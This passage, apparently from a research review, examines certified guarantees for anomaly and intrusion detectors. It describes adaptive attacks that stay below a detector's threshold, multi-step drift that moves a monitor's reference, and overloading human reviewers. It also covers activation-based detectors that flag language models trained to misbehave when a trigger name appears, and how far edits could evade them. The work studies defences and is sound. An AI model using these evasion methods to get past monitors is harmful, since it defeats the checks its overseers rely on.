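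This argument is strongest against certificates for live inputs, because nobody knows whether those inputs are attacks. It is weaker when a security team computes floors for known attacks. If a known attack has a floor of R, the detector flags every altered version within distance R of it, and the team doesn't need to know which original an incoming input came from. The problem returns if the team treats accepted inputs as safer the further they are from the boundary. In the example of the spherical detector with radius 5, an intrusion disguised well enough to sit at the centre is 5 from the boundary, as far as any accepted input can be.

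Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates help attackers. An adversary who learns that no evasion exists within a distance of 5 can skip that region, so they recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. They conclude that a certificate doesn't measure the effort an attack requires, but elsewhere they call the certified radius a reliable proxy for the attacker's effort. These statements are compatible only if the first is about searching for an evasion and the second is about altering the input. Knowing the certified radius shortens the search, but the adversary still has to change the input by at least 5.

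The complaint that certified radii are too small is harder to answer. Many are too small to rule out changes that a person couldn't see, and a radius of 2 means little unless we know how far apart the data are. For an anomaly detector, the natural comparison is the distance from the anomaly to the nearest normal input that the detector accepts. A radius of 2 is nearly the best possible if that distance is 2.1, but may leave a lot of room for improvement if it is 50.

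The paper accepts the reply that incomplete protection is still protection, but argues that the word "guarantee" is likely to make users complacent about other defences. It includes no measurements of user behaviour to test this prediction.

A better reply is that a proved lower bound is the only claim about evasion that holds against attacks nobody has thought of yet. Cullen and colleagues themselves describe how adversarial training stopped single-step attacks, so researchers developed multi-step ones, and how defensive distillation countered those until other researchers broke it. A certificate ends this cycle within its radius because the proof covers every change of that size, however the adversary finds it. But this reply doesn't justify a bound that is too small or in the wrong unit. Even a valid proof, which nothing in the position paper refutes, doesn't show that a real adversary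 will stay within the budget.

### A limit tied to a physical quantity

*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) compared how well several defences withstood a fixed attack and an attacker who knew each defence's threshold. In the maintenance system it studied, a neural network estimates from sensor readings how many operating cycles a machine has left, and a language model uses the estimate to decide on maintenance. An adversary who alters the readings slightly can make a healthy machine seem close to failure, or a failing one seem healthy.

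Remaining life never rises, and it falls by at most one cycle per cycle of use. ConfGuard uses this fact to check each estimate. It takes the last 30 estimates it accepted, subtracts the cycles that have passed since each one, and finds the median. If the new estimate is below this median by more than a set tolerance, ConfGuard refers the case to a person. A similar rule catches estimates that are too high.

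Suppose the earlier estimates imply that 100 cycles remain, the honest new estimate is 102, and the tolerance is 20. The adversary can then push the estimate down to 80 without detection, a shift of 22. In general, the largest undetected shift in one step is the tolerance plus the gap between the honest estimate and the monitor's reference value.

The tests used simulated data from 100 jet engines. The fixed attack adds the same small pattern to every set of readings and shifts the estimate by 65 cycles on average. The attack columns show how often each attack could trigger needless maintenance on a healthy engine.

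| Defence | Clean cases sent to a person | Fixed attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 70.2% | – |
| Adversarial training | – | 3.7% | 48.5% |
| Flagging disagreement between networks | 5.0% | 23.5% | 92.5% |
| Mahalanobis detector on the readings | 1.9% | 0% | 50.4% |
| Physical check | 2.7% | 0.6% | 4.6% |

The Mahalanobis detector made no errors against the fixed attack. But an attacker who searched for changes that kept the detector's score below the threshold succeeded in every case tried, with a median shift of 54 cycles.

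Arunkumar and colleagues say that nothing in a learned detector's construction limits how far an attacker can go undetected. This needs some qualification, because the smallest change that gets a flagged input past a Mahalanobis detector is easy to compute. Here, however, the adversary starts with normal readings and looks for the most harmful ones that the detector still accepts. Limiting that harm requires a bound on how much the life estimate can vary within the acceptance region, for example one derived from a Lipschitz constant for the estimating network. The physical check limits the estimate directly, so it works no matter how sharply the network's output changes with its input.

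The physical limit caps the harm that an undetected sensor change of any size can do. It doesn't give the smallest sensor change that would cause that harm, so it isn't a certified lower bound on evasion effort.

The low figure of 4.6% also depends on the threshold for ordering maintenance. The paper gives a rule that triggers maintenance when the top of a range around the estimate is below 25 cycles, but its results fit a rule that uses the bottom of the range. The range extends 27.9 cycles either way, so the second rule triggers maintenance when the estimate falls below about 53 cycles. With a tolerance of about 20 cycles, an attacker can trigger this in one step only if the engine's history implies fewer than about 73 remaining cycles.

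The limit applies to each step, but an attacker can take many steps. The monitor adds each small shift it accepts to the history it uses to judge the next one, much as planted inputs move a centroid. An attacker can push an engine from the maximum estimate of 125 cycles to a false alarm in as few as four steps, and a persistent attacker succeeded in 63.8% of healthy cases. Updating the reference only at a human inspection every 25 cycles reduced the success rate to 48.0%. With inspections every 50 cycles, the rate was 65.5% because the reference was out of date by then.

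An attacker can also try to overload the staff. One attack made the monitor refer 96.1% of cases to a person, and the paper offers no defence against this.

The guarantee on the monitor's false alarm rate also didn't describe the system in use. Arunkumar and colleagues first set the tolerance for a target rate of 5%, treating each set of readings separately. The running monitor, in a version with a history of five estimates, referred 14.0% of clean cases. A rejected estimate doesn't enter the history, so the monitor judges the next ones against older values and may reject those too. Calibrating on entire engine histories reduced the rate to 3.4%.

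### Guarantees that assume a particular adversary

A guarantee can also fail when the adversary behaves differently from the one assumed in the proof. In *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, Li (2026) studied supervised language models like those in the smoothing tests on network traffic, using five traffic categories. The method uses calibration data to set a threshold, much as an anomaly detector does.

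The method, conformal prediction, returns a set of possible labels. Coverage is how often the set contains the correct label, and it is at least 95% if new traffic resembles the calibration data. When Li randomly altered the features that a sender controls, coverage fell to 39% on one data set and 9% on another. Calibrating on traffic with the same kind of random changes brought it back to about 95%. On the first data set, though, this required sets with an average of 4.2 of the five labels, which give an analyst very little information.

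Li then simulated an adversary who tries 20 changes, queries the classifier's score for each and keeps the worst. Coverage fell to 87–88% for one model and 76–79% for another. Li acknowledges that an adversary who also targets the calibrated threshold could do more damage, but did not test one. This omission is important because the Mahalanobis detector in the engine study failed against such an adversary. The measured coverage is only an upper bound on coverage under the worst attack.

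Li also proves an exact guarantee for a more restricted classifier, which uses only features that the adversary can't change. If the adversary can change the packet count, for example, the classifier must exclude both the count and any feature computed from it, such as the packet rate. Changing the excluded features then has no effect on the score, so no amount of effort spent on them can evade the classifier, whatever the adversary knows about the threshold.

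On data from internet-connected devices, restricting the model left five features and reduced accuracy from over 99% to 86–92%. With all features available, the attack cut accuracy to 5–12%. Li reports that 180 attacks left the restricted model's input unchanged. This shows that the software implements the idea correctly, but it isn't independent evidence about real attackers, because the attacks altered only features that the model ignores.

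The guarantee depends on the adversary being unable to change five features. One is the duration of the connection, but a sender can extend that by delaying packets, and Zaro includes it among the features an attacker controls. Three others count or total what the server sends back, which a sender may influence by choosing what to request.

Li notes that the guarantee doesn't carry over to a system that scores all the features and uses the restricted feature set only for some inputs. Coverage also doesn't guarantee detection, because a set of predicted labels containing both "benign" and the correct attack label counts as a success but is useful only if someone investigates.

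### Attacks that already look normal

Zaro had planned to use altered versions of known attacks as a stand-in for new ones, but a check with unseen attack families showed that the stand-in was unrealistic. The table compares the two tests for four supervised detectors at a 1% false alarm rate. The first column gives the lowest detection rate under any attack tried when the adversary could roughly double a typical feature. For the second column, Zaro left each of six attack families out of training in turn.

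| Detector | Altered known attacks flagged | Unseen families flagged | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7% | 76.2% | 24 |
| Boosted trees | 99.7% | 40.2% | 60 |
| Convolutional network | 90.9% | 25.8% | 65 |
| Transformer | 94.6% | 22.8% | 72 |

Weak attacks can't explain the gap for the tree ensembles, because an exact search certified that at least 99.8% of the tested attack connections stayed flagged at this budget. Most altered connections in the main experiment broke some arithmetic relation between features, such as total bytes divided by duration, but gaps of 24 to 70 points remained after the dependent features were recomputed. On a second, related traffic dataset, the gaps for three of the detectors were 16 to 68 points.

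A floor covers only the points near one particular attack. In the spherical example, the known attack (6, 8) has a floor of 5. Suppose a new attack appears at (3, 0). The detector accepts it unaltered, so evasion takes no effort. The floor of 5 is still correct because the new attack is about 8.5 from the known one, outside the certified region.

Training on known attacks helps a detector recognise a new one only if the detector responds to features they share. All four detectors recognised distributed denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target from many machines, without having seen any in training. Zaro suggests that these resemble the ordinary denial-of-service attacks in the training data. The reverse did not hold for the neural detectors, which flagged only about 4% of the ordinary attacks after training that included the distributed kind.

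Detection also depended partly on chance. The transformer flagged 88% of unseen botnet traffic in one training run and none in the other four. That test used only 221 connections per run, but it illustrates that a certificate for known attacks can be a poor guide to how well a detector catches new ones.

Anomaly detectors are meant to catch attacks that nobody knew of when the detector was built. When one flags such an attack, the methods described earlier can compute a lower bound for it from the detector itself. They can't compute a bound for an attack the detector already accepts. Zaro's two anomaly detectors accepted most attacks at a 1% false alarm rate, which left fewer inputs to certify than with any of the supervised detectors.

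A more informative test would hold out some attack families and report the share of their inputs whose proved lower bound on evasion effort exceeds a stated budget. This share cannot exceed the ordinary detection rate on those families, so the ordinary rate gives a quick upper limit on what a certificate could achieve.

### Detectors on a language model's activations

Some anomaly detectors monitor a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. They are meant to flag answers that the model produced in an unusual way, even if the answers look ordinary.

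Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name from another. The detectors learned from the activations on easy prompts with names from the first group. The test used harder prompts with new names from both groups.

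The best detector for each arithmetic task and model had an AUROC between 0.976 and 1.000. Results on other tasks were mixed, and for Llama the best scores on the five other tasks ranged from 0.558 to 0.741. Llama hadn't properly learned the faulty behaviour on three of these tasks, so there was little to detect. It had learned the behaviour on the other two, answering questions about city populations and judging sentiment, but the best scores there were still only 0.581 and 0.741. Averaged over tasks, a Mahalanobis detector scored 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama.

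Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector worked across all models and tasks. Detectors may have succeeded in an earlier version of the test partly by recognising the name itself, since using more names usually made detection harder. Nobody in these tests tried to evade the detectors.

For a Mahalanobis detector, the formulas given earlier yield an exact minimum distance in activation space. Write a(x) for the activations that a text x produces, and suppose that every accepted set of activations is at least R from a(x). Any altered text x′ that evades the detector must then satisfy

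‖a(x′) − a(x)‖ ≥ R

This is a valid bound, but an adversary edits words, not activations. Converting it requires a second number, K, the furthest that any single edit to any text can move the activations. By the triangle inequality, n edits move them by at most nK, so

number of edits needed ≥ R/K

If R is 12 and K is 3, evasion takes at least four edits. If K is 30, the formula gives 0.4, so it proves only what was already known, that the adversary must make at least one edit.

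Johnston and colleagues don't derive such a K, and their experiments give some reason to expect a large one. Replacing a name is a single edit, yet it can change how the model answers the whole question. In the arithmetic tasks, prompts with the two groups of names produced activations different enough for some detectors to separate them perfectly. Restoring the original kind of name could get a flagged prompt accepted, but an adversary would gain nothing because the model would go back to answering correctly. A bound on activation distance doesn't distinguish this harmless change from a real evasion, in which the model still misbehaves.

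As with the slope of a neural network, measuring many edits and taking the largest effect wouldn't prove a value for K. A bound computed through all the layers of a language model would probably be very loose. Further training would also change the model's activations, so R and K would have to be recomputed.

Random deletion, which Huang and colleagues used for program files, might avoid the conversion. Randomly deleting words from a prompt would give a bound measured directly in edits. This would be useful only if the detector still recognised the unusual behaviour with many of the words missing, and each certificate would require running the language model hundreds or thousands of times.
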